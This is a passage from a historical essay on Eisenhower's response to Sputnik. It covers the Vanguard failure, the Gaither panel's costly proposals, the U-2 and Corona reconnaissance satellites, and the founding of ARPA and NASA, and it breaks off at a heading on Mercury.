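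He did give way on one point. The day after Sputnik 1, von Braun had told Neil McElroy, the incoming secretary of defense, that the Vanguard rocket "will never make it" and that the army could launch a satellite in 60 days. McElroy considered the offer and, after Sputnik 2, told the army to go ahead. The United States now had a second rocket assigned to the same scientific task, although science alone would not have required it.

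Vanguard was also rushed. Its original schedule had a dozen launches, each testing more of the rocket than the last, with no full attempt at orbit until the seventh. But officials had told reporters that an American satellite was coming soon, so an early test with a tiny satellite on top became, in *Newsweek*'s words, "the U.S. answer to the Soviet challenge". The launch site at Cape Canaveral, previously closed to outsiders, now admitted the press, with two flatbed trailers for the photographers. For four days, reporters covered every faulty valve and postponement.

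At 11.45 a.m. on 6 December, with television cameras recording, the Vanguard rocket rose about four feet, fell back and exploded. The satellite was thrown clear and kept beeping. Newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Stayputnik", and a Soviet delegate at the United Nations asked his American colleagues whether they wanted to apply for Soviet technical aid to backward nations. Eisenhower was recovering from a stroke he had suffered in late November.

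Rockets of that period often blew up on test, and this one had not flown before with all three stages live. The humiliation came largely from presenting a test as a contest. Eisenhower had concluded in May that the government should avoid bragging until a satellite had worked, but within a few months his officials had ignored this. The Soviet government had announced Sputnik only after it had gone round the earth. At the October meeting Alan Waterman, the director of the National Science Foundation, had counted American openness as an asset. Openness helped a scientific project but was a handicap in a race for prestige, because a side that hides its failures appears to have none. In *Publicity Concerning U.S. Earth Satellite Tests*, Killian told Eisenhower that a single Defense Department office would in future control the release of information about tests. He added that the department would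 also try, "with limited prospect of success", to keep uninvited observers away from the base.

The army launched the 31-pound Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, a little under three months after it got the order. While others celebrated a great triumph, Eisenhower told his aides, "Let's not make too great a hullabaloo over this." He was consistent in treating neither Sputnik nor Explorer as evidence of how strong the United States was.

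### What the Gaither panel wanted

While the public argued about satellites, a group of outside experts urged Eisenhower, in a secret report, to start a crash programme many times larger than anything proposed for space. Their work had begun as a study of fallout shelters. On 4 April 1957, six months before Sputnik, the National Security Council had ordered several studies of whether the federal government should build them, and it gave one to this group, led by H. Rowan Gaither of the Ford Foundation. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Gaither fell ill in September and that Robert Sprague, an industrialist, took over as director. More than ninety people took part, and the advisers included Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense, and John McCloy, who had run the American occupation of Germany.

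The panel's instructions were to compare active ways of protecting civilians in a nuclear attack, such as shooting down bombers, with passive ones, such as shelters. It was also to consider the deterrent value of American retaliatory forces and the economic effects of any large change. The text, which Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production reprinted as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), shows that the second task became more important than the first. The panel reasoned that the best way to protect a city was to prevent the war, and that this depended almost entirely on the Strategic Air Command's bombers.

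Those bombers stood on a limited number of known airfields. A surprise attack in a quiet period, when crews were not on alert, might destroy most of the bombers before they could take off. Soviet ICBMs would cut the warning from hours to minutes. The panel thought that the Soviet Union might be able to attack with ICBMs by 1959, that the United States would probably have neither a comparable force nor a working warning system by then, and that the danger would last until 1961 or 1962. Failing to act at once, it said, would create an "unacceptable" risk.

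So they gave first priority to keeping perhaps 500 bombers ready to leave within the warning time, spreading the rest over more airfields, and building better radars and hardened shelters for the aircraft. They also wanted to increase the first force of intermediate-range missiles, for bases overseas, from 60 to 240, and the first force of ICBMs from 80 to 600. They wanted the navy to have about three times the six Polaris missile submarines planned for 1965.

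The civilian measures came second. The panel wanted a fallout shelter for everyone, to keep out the radioactive dust that drifts down after a nuclear explosion. Such shelters would not withstand a nearby blast, but people outside the blast zone would have one to five hours to reach them. In the panel's middle case, a 2,500-megaton attack, about half of an unprotected population would become casualties, and fallout shelters would save nearly half of those. The panel knew of no other defence that would save more lives for the money. It put off a decision on blast shelters, which would have cost another $20 billion to $30 billion.

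### The sum

The defence budget stood at $38 billion a year. The panel assumed that this would continue and set out its own measures as additions to it. In billions of dollars, they came to:

| Budget year | Deterrent forces | Protection of civilians | Total addition | Increase on $38 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 2.87 | 1.86 | 4.73 | 12% |
| 1960 | 4.56 | 4.38 | 8.94 | 24% |
| 1961 | 5.04 | 6.88 | 11.92 | 31% |
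| 1962 | 3.65 | 6.01 | 9.66 | 25% |
| 1963 | 2.97 | 6.00 | 8.97 | 24% |
| Five years | 19.09 | 25.13 | 44.22 | 23% |

Full acceptance would have cost $44.22 billion over five years, or about $8.8 billion a year, which is 23 per cent of $38 billion. The budget would have reached almost $50 billion in 1961. The extra spending in an average year would have been eighty times the cost of the whole Vanguard programme.

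The actual cost might have been higher. The middle column covers air defence, missile defence for cities and fallout shelters, yet the panel elsewhere priced the shelters alone at about $25 billion. The panel also expected further costs after 1963 but did not estimate them.

The two halves of the panel's proposals differed greatly in cost. The deterrent measures alone would have added $3.8 billion a year, or 10 per cent, and the panel projected that existing taxes would cover them in all five years, though with only $130 million to spare in the first. With the civilian measures added, it projected a deficit in four of the five years. These projections assumed uninterrupted economic growth of 3.5 per cent a year, but a recession had already begun.

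The panel said that the full programme would require higher taxes, more federal debt and cuts elsewhere, and would probably slow highway building. It also noted that defence had taken 14 per cent of national output during the Korean War, more than all its proposals would require. The country could afford the programme for a few years, but Eisenhower doubted that it could do so indefinitely without changing its economy for the worse.

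### Eisenhower's objections

Eisenhower heard the panel's presentation on 7 November, in the meeting where he complained about his speech. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for that day, he asked how much of the national product Americans would accept spending on defence, and whether the panel wanted government controls on the economy. His administration had abolished the wartime controls on taking office because it believed the economy would grow faster without them. If the country was going to need controls again, he said, it had better impose them promptly. He also reminded the panel that he had asked Congress for more defence money that year and pleaded for it on television, but Congress had cut the request.

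McCloy doubted that improving the bomber force and air defence would require controls. He was much less sure about the shelters and wanted more time to think about them. His reply was awkward for Eisenhower because it implied that the shelters might threaten the free economy but the military improvements probably would not.

Eisenhower invited Foster Dulles to speak about the allies. Dulles said that if the United States built shelters for its own people and the British and French could not do the same, "we could surely write off all of our European Allies". An alliance depends on each member believing that the others will share its danger. The panel had the opposite worry, that if Americans had no protection, the allies and the Russians might doubt that Washington would risk using its bombers to defend Europe. Both fears were reasonable, and nobody at the meeting settled which was greater.

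Dulles also argued that the contest was not mainly military. The Soviet Union had gained the most territory between 1945 and 1950, when American military superiority was at its height, and had gained little since, although it now had nuclear weapons. If the United States spent all its resources preparing for a war that might never come, it could lose the economic and political struggle already under way. His one exception was the power to do the Soviet Union unbearable damage, which had to be preserved no matter what.

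Eisenhower said that if the people in the room were in the Kremlin, they would probably adopt the whole programme, whatever it did to their population. He argued that an American government could not do this, and had to avoid both panic and complacency while persuading the public that the problem was tough but that the country could lick it. He had been making the same argument since 1953, when he warned his advisers about the garrison state.

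The panel presented its strongest case last. After the main meeting, Sprague told a small group in the president's office how few bombers could have taken off in time on a recent day when the force was not on alert. He said the air force had improved matters since then, but the weakness needed urgent correction. This evidence came from observing American airfields and did not depend on guesses about Soviet missiles. The main remedy, keeping more crews ready to fly, was also far cheaper than 600 ICBMs or shelters for the whole population. The minutes record a question from Dulles, an answer from Sprague and the president's thanks.

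### The leak, and the money Eisenhower did accept

At the end of the main meeting, Eisenhower remarked that it would be interesting to test how long the morning's business could be kept secret. The National Security Council's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting* describes how his staff took special precautions and circulated the 28-page report only to officials who needed it. The *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* both published accounts of the report before the end of the year.

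The leak of the Gaither report hurt Eisenhower more than the report itself had. Readers learned that a panel of eminent men, many of them Republicans and bankers, had told the president that the country was in grave danger, and that he was not following their advice. McGeorge Bundy, later Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote that Eisenhower came to feel he had suffered a "double barrelled shock" from Sputnik and Gaither. Early in 1958 Nelson Rockefeller, who had urged Eisenhower in 1955 to win the satellite race, sponsored a similar public warning written by Henry Kissinger, then a young Harvard academic. When a television host offered free copies, more than 200,000 people asked for one.

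Eisenhower refused to publish the Gaither report. It stayed secret until January 1973, when a review committee chaired by his son, John Eisenhower, released it after an appeal by The New York Times.

The proposals went to the departments for comment, and in January 1958 the Council took them up again and ordered reports through the year on air defence, the retaliatory forces and shelters. The panel had wanted about $25 billion for shelters. In April Eisenhower approved a modest scheme of research, planning and some shelters in new federal buildings, at an estimated first-year cost of $28.5 million. Gerard Smith informed the secretary of state, in *Memorandum from Smith (S/P) to John Foster Dulles*, that by July the budget office had cut this to $11.35 million and had not yet sent the request to Congress.

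Eisenhower was more willing to spend on weapons. Under pressure, he accepted about $2 billion in extra defence money, through a supplement to the current year's budget in January 1958 and additions that spring to the next year's request. To offset this, he sought "at least a token reduction in the 'butter' side of government" and cut spending on hospitals and urban development. He offered no such money for exploration, telling his cabinet that he would like to know what was on the far side of the Moon, "but I won't pay to find out this year".

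Two billion dollars was about 5 per cent of the defence budget and well under half of what the panel wanted for 1959 alone, but roughly 70 per cent of the $2.87 billion it proposed for the deterrent forces that year. The comparison is loose, because the money covered two budget years and did not all go to the panel's projects. The Joint Committee's 1976 foreword concludes that Eisenhower neither endorsed nor carried out the recommendations, apart from a slight increase in defence spending. That is fair for the programme as a whole, but in the first year he came closer to the panel on weapons than the foreword suggests. Most of what he refused was the shelters and the much larger sums that would have followed.

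### What he could not tell the public

Eisenhower's confidence rested partly on the U-2 photographs, which he could not mention. According to American Heritage, they gave him evidence that the Soviet Union was behind in ICBMs and showed no preparations for a first strike. "We can still destroy Russia," he told his cabinet. "We know it."

Eisenhower could not cite the photographs without admitting that American aircraft were violating Soviet airspace. He feared that this would hurt his chances of reaching agreement with Khrushchev on Berlin and nuclear testing, and it might also have ended the flights. He did not want to advertise American superiority either, because the Soviet government might have responded by building more weapons. The Russians already knew about the U-2 but lacked a missile that could reach it, so for the time being the secrecy mainly kept Americans from learning of the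 flights. Eisenhower could only ask the public to trust his judgement as a general.

American Heritage states that the Gaither panel did not know about the flights either, but that may be too sweeping. In their covering letter, the panel's leaders wrote that special members had seen "particularly sensitive studies and Intelligence information", and in the report they urged the government to use every existing means of gathering facts about the Soviet Union "even if some risks have to be taken". These passages suggest that someone on the panel had at least heard of the U-2. But the panel also complained of having "too few solid facts" about Soviet strength, and it filled the gaps by assuming rapid Soviet progress.

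The U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the absence of missile sites in its pictures did not prove that there were none elsewhere. Eisenhower's evidence was incomplete, though he had much more of it than his critics did. More flights could have covered more of the country, but each one risked an aircraft and a pilot. A reconnaissance satellite would avoid both risks, but in early 1958 the air force's was still years from flying.

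## Reconnaissance satellites: what the administration wanted from space

Eisenhower wanted photographs of the Soviet interior because many of his other decisions depended on what was there. If the Soviet Union had hundreds of ICBMs, the Gaither panel was right and he needed to spend many billions more, but most of that money would be wasted if it had only a few. Hall observes that in the early 1950s American intelligence could not gauge the nature and extent of the Soviet threat, which left the president with little basis for judging how much preparation was enough. Being first into orbit or first to the Moon would not have helped him decide how much to spend.

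The Soviet government had much less need of such pictures. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a February 1960 meeting at which Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's national security assistant, said the Soviets already had a great deal of information about the United States. Satellite reconnaissance was therefore not important to them, he said, while to the Americans it was "of tremendous importance". A Soviet officer could learn a good deal just by reading American newspapers and the published hearings of Congress.

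*The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992) describes how little information came out of the Soviet Union. By 1949 Soviet security had made agents, travellers, intercepted letters and tapped telephones almost useless as sources. The intelligence agencies questioned prisoners of war returning from Soviet camps and studied captured German photographs that were going out of date. American aircraft flew along the borders and made short flights inland where they found gaps in the radar, and one got 450 miles into Siberia to photograph Igarka. But from 1950 Soviet fighters attacked aircraft that came near. They shot down a navy patrol plane over the Baltic that April and a navy bomber near Vladivostok the following year. The air force also tried balloons with cameras, but nobody could steer them, and Hall notes that they were as likely to photograph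 Siberian forest as a factory.

### Four years of the U-2

The U-2 could reach the parts of the country that these aircraft could not, and it flew too high for Soviet fighters. Eisenhower gave it to the CIA, with civilian pilots, because he and his scientific advisers feared that losing a military aircraft deep inside the Soviet Union could lead to war. It first crossed Soviet territory in July 1956. According to Astronautics Now, a spaceflight website, the flights of 4 and 5 July showed that the Soviet Union did not have the large fleet of long-range Bison bombers that Americans had feared.

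Soviet radar tracked the aircraft from the start, as Drew Ex Machina's *The First Discoverer Missions* (2019) recounts, and American officials knew they could use it for only a limited time. Every flight also needed Eisenhower's permission. The programme's managers kept asking for more, but Eisenhower doubted that invading another country's airspace was prudent or proper, and he agreed only reluctantly. The flights were therefore sporadic. They went to the places analysts most wanted to see, but in almost four years they missed more than four-fifths of Soviet territory.

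On 1 May 1960 Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 deep inside the Soviet Union, and its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was captured. Washington first said a weather aircraft had strayed off course, but had to abandon the story when the Soviet government revealed that Powers was alive. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later, and Eisenhower forbade any more flights over the Soviet Union. He had lost his best source of intelligence on Soviet missiles, and no satellite was yet ready to replace it.

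### A crash programme of his own

The air force had been working towards a satellite for years. In 1951, RAND described one that would carry a television camera and transmit its pictures by radio. In March 1955, according to Drew Ex Machina, the air force issued a formal requirement for new ways to photograph Soviet territory. The resulting satellite project, WS-117L, grew to include several designs. One would intercept Soviet electronic signals, another would take photographs on film, scan them in orbit and transmit the images, and a third would return the exposed film to earth in a capsule.

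*CORONA*, a short history by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, describes how Eisenhower's advisers chose among them. Killian and Land, who by then sat on the president's board of intelligence consultants, doubted that anybody could build a good enough scanning system with existing technology, and they thought the air force was moving too slowly. In October 1957 the board urged Eisenhower to find an interim system that could be ready sooner. In December the two men met with Goodpaster, with the general in charge of WS-117L, and with Richard Bissell, who ran the U-2 programme for the CIA. They agreed to take the film capsule out of WS-117L and build it separately as a "crash" effort. Eisenhower approved the project, code-named Corona, on 7 February 1958, a week after Explorer 1 reached orbit.

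Eisenhower complained about the flood of proposals for crash programmes, but he started one himself with Corona. He objected to letting Soviet launches set the American timetable, whereas Corona had a deadline because the U-2 would be useful only until Soviet defences could reach it. Corona's capsule was also meant to be a stopgap until the air force had something better.

Newspapers had linked WS-117L with spying soon after Sputnik. Eisenhower therefore had the air force pretend to cancel the film capsule and quietly pass it to the CIA, which had special powers to sign secret contracts. Bissell took charge with members of his U-2 team.

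The government could not hide the rockets, so it gave the launches a public name, Discoverer, and described them as a scientific and engineering series whose capsules would bring back living specimens. To support the story, engineers built several capsules that could hold a monkey, and in June 1959 they launched four black mice. The cover story caused trouble because scientists outside the programme took an interest in it and asked questions.

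### The Council sets a priority

The rest of WS-117L went through the National Security Council. In January 1958, according to the State Department's *Briefing Note for the 374th NSC Meeting*, Eisenhower gave certain missile and related programmes priority over all others. A satellite could join them if the secretary of defense found that it had key political, scientific, psychological or military importance. The order excluded Vanguard and the Jupiter-C by name, although these were the government's two public attempts to answer Sputnik. The word "psychological" allowed for a satellite useful mainly for prestige, but in April the Defense Department put forward the air force's reconnaissance satellite.

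The Council discussed it on 31 July. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 374th NSC Meeting*, Quarles explained that the reconnaissance programme was older than the scientific satellite and was meant to see what went on behind the Iron Curtain. The air force would start with test vehicles weighing from 20 to a few hundred pounds, launched on intermediate-range missiles. It would then use ICBMs to launch satellites of 3,000 to 4,000 pounds, and hoped to have the first in operation by March 1960.

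The Defense Department wanted approval to plan for eight test satellites that would carry reconnaissance equipment over the Soviet Union. It proposed to return to Eisenhower in early 1960 to settle the size of the working system. Killian tightened the wording so that the department would also have to get the president's permission to launch the satellites before the first one flew. The Joint Chiefs and the secretary of defense accepted this change, and Eisenhower approved the plan. The engineers could work quickly, but he kept the decision to launch for himself, much as he had kept control of the U-2 flights.

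The officials also had a proposed launching schedule. It listed at least ten launches on Thor rockets from California, beginning that November, and said they would carry no reconnaissance equipment. These launches became the Discoverer series, which carried Corona's cameras. Eisenhower and Killian, both at the meeting, had known about Corona for almost six months, but the minutes don't record either of them correcting the schedule. Its drafters may have meant only the earliest test flights. If not, the cover story was used even in a top-secret paper for the president's Council.

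### A camera, a capsule and an aircraft

The air force launched Discoverer southwards over the Pacific from Camp Cooke in California, into an orbit that passed near both poles, so that it could photograph every part of the Soviet Union. The first Corona cameras had a 24-inch focal length lens, which swept from side to side across the satellite's path to cover a wide strip. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* puts the smallest object they could detect at 35 to 40 feet. From 100 miles up, the lens reduced the ground about 260,000 times, so a building 40 feet wide was less than a twentieth of a millimetre wide on the film. The satellite also travelled 40 feet in about a six-hundredth of a second, so the camera had to compensate for that motion to avoid blurring the picture. The U-2, flying at about 13 miles, took much sharper photographs.

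The exposed film wound into a capsule on the satellite. At the end of the flight the capsule separated, small jets set it spinning to keep it steady, and a rocket motor slowed it until it fell out of orbit. A parachute opened lower down. Near Hawaii, an air force transport plane trailing hooks tried to catch the parachute before the capsule reached the sea. The motor had to fire at the right moment, because the capsule was travelling at nearly 5 miles a second and a ten-second delay would move the landing point by almost 50 miles.

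### Twelve failures

The NRO counts twelve failed missions before the first capsule was recovered. That count leaves out the first attempt, on 21 January 1959, which ended when small rockets on the upper stage fired too early. The satellite launched on 28 February became the first to enter a polar orbit, but ground stations received its signals only now and then. In April a capsule intended for Hawaii came down near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, and nobody found it. In June a rocket carrying mice fell into the Pacific. Three weeks later the programme launched a camera for the first time, although no capsule had yet returned safely, and that launch failed too.

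When satellites with cameras reached orbit, the film snapped because its acetate base turned brittle in a vacuum, a fault that high-altitude tests had not revealed. Eastman Kodak replaced it with a polyester film that weighed half as much. Engineers also suspected that the hot-gas jets were making the capsule tumble end over end instead of spinning on its axis, so they changed to cold gas, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They could find many of these faults only by flying, and every flight was public. Newspapers could report that another science satellite had failed, but not that Eisenhower was still waiting for pictures of Soviet missile sites.

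### Hurrying in private

At the February 1960 conference, Eisenhower's officials reviewed the two ways of getting pictures from a satellite to the ground, by radio and by recovering the film. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had succeeded Killian as science adviser, passed on Land's warning that Samos, the air force satellite that was to transmit its pictures by radio, was very complex. Land still thought it should be the ultimate goal. Samos would have a resolution of 20 feet. An interpreter can identify only objects about two and a half times that size, so the smallest recognisable object would be about 50 feet across. By the same rule, an interpreter using the first Corona film could identify objects of about 100 feet, enough for an airfield but not for a single missile. Kistiakowsky wanted the greatest effort to go into recovering film. Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research,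 replied that the air force had made recovery its top priority about three months earlier.

The conference then considered a satellite that could destroy other satellites. York said it would take about seven years and a lot of money, and that work would have to start now if the country wanted one. Kistiakowsky was uneasy because the government was supporting proposals for the peaceful use of space, which they defined in a way that would permit reconnaissance. At this point Gray made his remark about the difference in need and suggested concentrating on detecting and inspecting satellites instead of shooting them down. His reasoning was sound, because if both countries started destroying satellites, the one that depended on them more would lose more. When Kistiakowsky recommended keeping the interceptor project out of public view, Eisenhower agreed and said the government should simply say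 that it was investigating outer space.

Secrecy about cameras also complicated arms control. Christian Herter, now secretary of state, asked whether inspectors could check that satellites carried no explosives. York answered that they could on the ground, but that inspection would reveal which satellites were for reconnaissance. He saw no difficulty so long as an agreement allowed cameras.

In late May, after the loss of the U-2, Senator Johnson called for a crash programme to build reconnaissance satellites. Eisenhower had approved such a programme more than two years earlier but could not say so. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 445th Meeting of the National Security Council* records that his officials decided to look for ways to speed up the satellites, but to start nothing on a crash basis "until scientific analysis demonstrates real promise of success". The deputy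 secretary of defense, James Douglas, reported that the budget fully covered Discoverer and an early-warning satellite called Midas, but that Samos might need another $50 million. Eisenhower asked Kistiakowsky to look into it.

Herter also told the Council about a remark Khrushchev had made at the failed Paris summit. When the French president, Charles de Gaulle, chided him about a Soviet spacecraft that was crossing Paris sixteen to eighteen times a day, Khrushchev answered that he did not care how many satellites flew over his territory. Eisenhower remembered him adding that anyone might take all the pictures he wished. This was the most useful thing a Soviet leader had yet said about freedom of space, and Eisenhower thought his officials might quote it, but Herter pointed out that there were no official notes of the meeting. Khrushchev also risked little by saying it, since no satellite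 had yet returned a photograph of his missile bases.

Eisenhower wanted to say little about reconnaissance satellites in public. He thought detailed descriptions would reveal what the satellites could do, and that it would be wrong to suggest they could supply the same information as the U-2. Kistiakowsky had just told him that the prospects for a resolution of one foot did not look good. When Gray mentioned Senator Henry Jackson's proposal to hand reconnaissance satellites to the United Nations, Eisenhower said he would gladly do it if every other nation did the same.

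### The film of August 1960

Discoverer XIII took off on 10 August 1960 without film, and its capsule came back undamaged, the first object recovered from orbit. The air force launched Discoverer XIV with a camera aboard on 18 August. This was the ninth attempt at a reconnaissance flight, according to ASPRS, an American society of photographic mapping specialists. A transport plane caught its capsule in the air the next day.

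The satellite's 3,000 feet of film showed 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, about a fifth of the country. In a day, a single satellite photographed more of the Soviet Union than the U-2 had in four years, without putting a pilot at risk. The CIA's report on the pictures, which This Day in Aviation quotes, listed anti-aircraft missile sites, a nuclear weapons research centre, several new airfields and many towns. The satellite programme, intended as a stopgap, stayed in use until May 1972 and flew 145 missions, and its later cameras could resolve objects of 5 to 7 feet. The programme's pictures later corrected American estimates of the Soviet missile force.

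### What the voters saw

The film arrived less than three months before the presidential election. The public knew about the Discoverer launches, including the failures, and could read that an American capsule had returned from orbit. On 19 August, the day the aircraft caught the film, the Soviet Union launched two dogs, Belka and Strelka, and later brought them back alive. The United States had recovered an object from orbit first, but the dogs made a better news story than the capsule, and the film, the country's most valuable cargo from space, was secret.

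Publishing the photographs might have answered some of the administration's critics, but it would also have shown Soviet commanders what the camera could detect and what they needed to hide. Khrushchev, who could shrug off satellites in a private conversation, might have felt obliged to object once the world's newspapers were printing pictures of his airfields. The August film alone could not have settled the argument about missiles either. It covered a fifth of the country, so a critic could still have claimed that the missiles were elsewhere.

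Eisenhower had the milder option of confirming that American satellites were photographing the Soviet Union while keeping the pictures secret. Khrushchev's remark in Paris would have made this somewhat easier to defend. But an announcement without evidence would have asked voters to keep taking his word, as they had since Sputnik, and it would have exposed the Discoverer cover story as false a few months after the U-2 cover story had collapsed. The government did not declassify Corona and most of its photographs until 1995.

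## The civilian space programme, 1958–1961: what was conceded and what was refused

Corona was secret, so it could not satisfy the many Americans who wanted their country to compete in space. Between 1958 and 1961 Eisenhower also built up a public programme, with a new civilian agency, rockets aimed at the Moon and seven astronauts in training. Other people proposed most of this, and he usually agreed once they had given him a reason besides beating the Russians, or once refusing had become more trouble than agreeing. He resisted hardest in his last weeks in office, when his advisers told him what it would cost to land a man on the Moon.

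### ARPA: one office over three services

After Sputnik, each of the armed services offered to take charge of space. *Into the Unknown Together* (Erickson, 2005), a history of early dealings between NASA and the military, describes some of their plans. In January 1958 the air force submitted a plan that would have cost $1.5 billion in the next budget year and included an intelligence post on the Moon. Brigadier General Homer Boushey argued that the Moon would make a superb base for retaliating against a Soviet attack. Lieutenant General Donald Putt told Congress that a lunar base would be only a first step towards stations on the planets. The army proposed firing a man into space under Project Adam, and justified this partly as research into carrying troops by missile.

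Eisenhower regretted leaving missiles to the separate services, which had quarrelled over them, and he didn't want the same to happen in space. In November 1957 Neil McElroy, the defense secretary, proposed that a single office, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), control all the services' space work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the plan, but Eisenhower backed it, and Congress provided the money on 12 February 1958. ARPA took over the country's space projects and usually contracted the work back to the service that had begun it. The services went on building rockets and satellites, but they could no longer start new programmes on their own authority. The air force had asked for $1.5 billion, and the Pentagon allowed it $177 million.

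Eisenhower valued ARPA as a means of restraint, although it looked like a response to Sputnik and McElroy presented it as one. Congress let it run civilian projects for only one year, and by September 1959 the Pentagon had returned its military space projects to the services.

### NASA: an agency Eisenhower had not asked for

On 4 February 1958, four days after Explorer 1 reached orbit, Eisenhower discussed space with Republican leaders from Congress. He preferred to leave all space activities to the Defense Department, because a second organisation would duplicate its work. He warned against "an all-out effort on each one of these possible glamor performances" before anyone had worked out what they would cost. He said he would rather have a good Redstone missile than be able to hit the Moon, because the United States had no enemies there.

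Within a month James Killian, his science adviser, had persuaded Eisenhower to accept a civilian agency. Many scientists feared that the military would neglect pure research. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a government body that researched aircraft, feared for its future as missiles replaced bombers. Hugh Dryden, its director, later recalled that it had "either got to be in space or run out of business". According to Erickson, Dryden and NACA's chairman both sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, the panel under Killian that was advising Eisenhower on the question.

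Killian's memorandum of 5 March recommended building the new agency around NACA. He pointed out that NACA already had 7,500 employees and $300 million worth of laboratories, and that it got on well with the armed services. He expected a vigorous civilian programme to advance science and protect the "international prestige of the United States". The military would keep missiles, reconnaissance satellites and anything else it needed for defence. Eisenhower approved the plan the next day and asked for a bill as soon as possible.

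Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July 1958. According to *NASA's Origins and the Dawn of the Space Age* (Portree, 1998), NASA opened on 1 October and absorbed all of NACA, which by then had about 8,000 employees, three large laboratories and an annual budget of $100 million. NASA later took over army and navy teams as well. By the end of 1960 it had more than 18,000 employees, though its administrator, Keith Glennan, estimated that fewer than 2,000 of them were new to the federal payroll.

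One historian whom Erickson quotes thinks Eisenhower endorsed NASA because "it was the least bureaucracy he could get away with". There is some truth in this, because Lyndon Johnson's hearings had made some new organisation almost certain. But a civilian agency also suited Eisenhower because it let the United States talk about the peaceful use of space while the air force prepared to photograph Soviet bases. He also wrote in his memoirs that peaceful research could affect national morale and "to some extent" national prestige, so the government should push it through a separate agency, while military work came first.

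The act did not settle how hard NASA should compete. Kay (2000) points out in *Contested Ground*, a study of the agency's changing purposes, that Congress listed eight broad aims and gave none priority. One was to preserve the United States as "a leader" in space science and technology. Eisenhower could accept the phrase because a country can be a leader without being first at everything, but a president who wanted to reach the Moon ahead of the Russians could work under the same law.

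### The education act

Eisenhower wanted an education law, though a smaller one than some Democrats had in mind. In January 1958 he asked Congress for a four-year emergency programme that included about 10,000 scholarships a year. Two Alabama Democrats, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, had long wanted federal aid to education. They saw that Sputnik might produce the votes for it and introduced a larger bill. Congress replaced the scholarships with low-interest loans and added money for graduate fellowships and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed on 2 September, authorised about $1 billion.

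He had insisted that the help be temporary, because he thought schools were the business of the states. Congress kept renewing it.

### Prestige becomes official policy

Killian's committee also worked out what the country might sensibly do in space. Eisenhower liked its briefing so much that he had it turned into a booklet for the public and wrote the foreword. The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Introduction to Outer Space* (1958) came out on 26 March, and newspapers and *Reader's Digest* reprinted it.

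The scientists gave four reasons for going into space, in this order: curiosity, defence, national prestige and scientific discovery. They wrote that being "strong and bold in space technology" would raise the standing of the United States and create confidence in its science, industry and armed forces. They were much less enthusiastic about weapons in orbit and bases on the Moon, most of which they judged clumsy ways of doing what could be done from the ground. One of them, Lee DuBridge of the California Institute of Technology, told Congress that firing a warhead at an enemy from the United States was easier than carrying it to the Moon and shooting it back.

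"Introduction to Outer Space", the 1958 pamphlet by the President's Science Advisory Committee, set out a timetable without dates. It sorted projects into "early", "later", "still later" and "much later", with weather and communications experiments in the first group, people in orbit in the second, and people on the Moon in the third. Readers could not use the timetable to tell whether the United States was ahead or behind, which suited Eisenhower.

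The National Security Council's secret *Preliminary U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (1958), which followed in August as NSC 5814/1, was more anxious in tone. Killian and the Defense Department had both helped to revise it. It repeated the sentence about being strong and bold almost word for word, but added that people everywhere had begun to treat success in space as a measure of a country's science, industry, military power and leadership in general. It warned that if the Soviet Union kept succeeding and the United States had nothing comparable to show, other countries might lose confidence in American leadership as a whole.

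The planners expected to stay behind for some years. They printed estimates of the earliest dates at which each country could reach various goals:

| Goal | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Probe to the Moon | 1958–59 | 1958–59 |
| Person in orbit, in a capsule | 1959–60 | 1960–63 |
| People flown around the Moon | 1961–62 | 1962–64 |
| People landed on the Moon | After 1965 | 1968 |

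These dates were estimates of what was possible, and the planners cautioned that the United States could not do everything on its list in time without taking resources from other programmes. They overestimated the Soviet Union, which did not orbit a man until April 1961 and never sent one around the Moon. The first American Moon landing came a year later than the date they gave.

While the Soviet lead lasted, the Council told officials to "judiciously select" projects that would make a good impression on the world. Each project also had to have scientific or military value, and none could upset the balance with other defence programmes. Eisenhower approved the policy on 18 August, and officials could now argue for a flight partly because it would impress people. In October 1957, Arthur Larson of the US Information Agency had asked the Council to plan for some of the next great firsts and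 got no support.

### Shooting at the Moon, and a voice from orbit

In its first year the public programme included five attempts to send a probe to the Moon. The launching schedule attached to NSC 5814/1 gave three to the air force and two to the army, with payloads of 15 to 26 pounds. ARPA had begun the project in March 1958, less than two months after Eisenhower's remark about having no enemies on the Moon. A probe could measure radiation and magnetic fields on the way, so it met his test of usefulness, but two services would hardly have hurried to launch five in six months just for the measurements. The closest passed about 37,000 miles from the Moon in March 1959. A Soviet probe hit the Moon that September.

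For the SCORE project, ARPA's director, Roy Johnson, wanted to put an entire Atlas missile into orbit with a radio and a tape recorder inside, to show that a satellite could receive, store and send on a message. Eisenhower agreed on condition that nobody announced the launch beforehand. Only 88 people knew the plan, and most of the launch crew thought they were testing a missile. The Atlas went up on 18 December 1958 and the next day broadcast a recording of Eisenhower conveying "America's wish for peace on Earth and goodwill toward men everywhere".

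The test was useful to the army, which wanted communications satellites. But the Christmas greeting and the president's own voice were meant to impress people, as was the official boast that this was the heaviest satellite yet. The United States had put nearly four tons into orbit, but almost all of it was empty missile. Nobody had counted as a satellite the spent rocket, weighing about seven tons, that followed Sputnik 1 into orbit.

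SCORE was the nearest Eisenhower came to ordering a space spectacular, and he had learned from the Vanguard explosion a year before not to risk a public failure. If the Atlas had failed, the public would have heard only of another missile test that had gone wrong. The launch was also cheap, because the air force had to fly its missiles anyway, and it committed him to nothing further.

### Mercury

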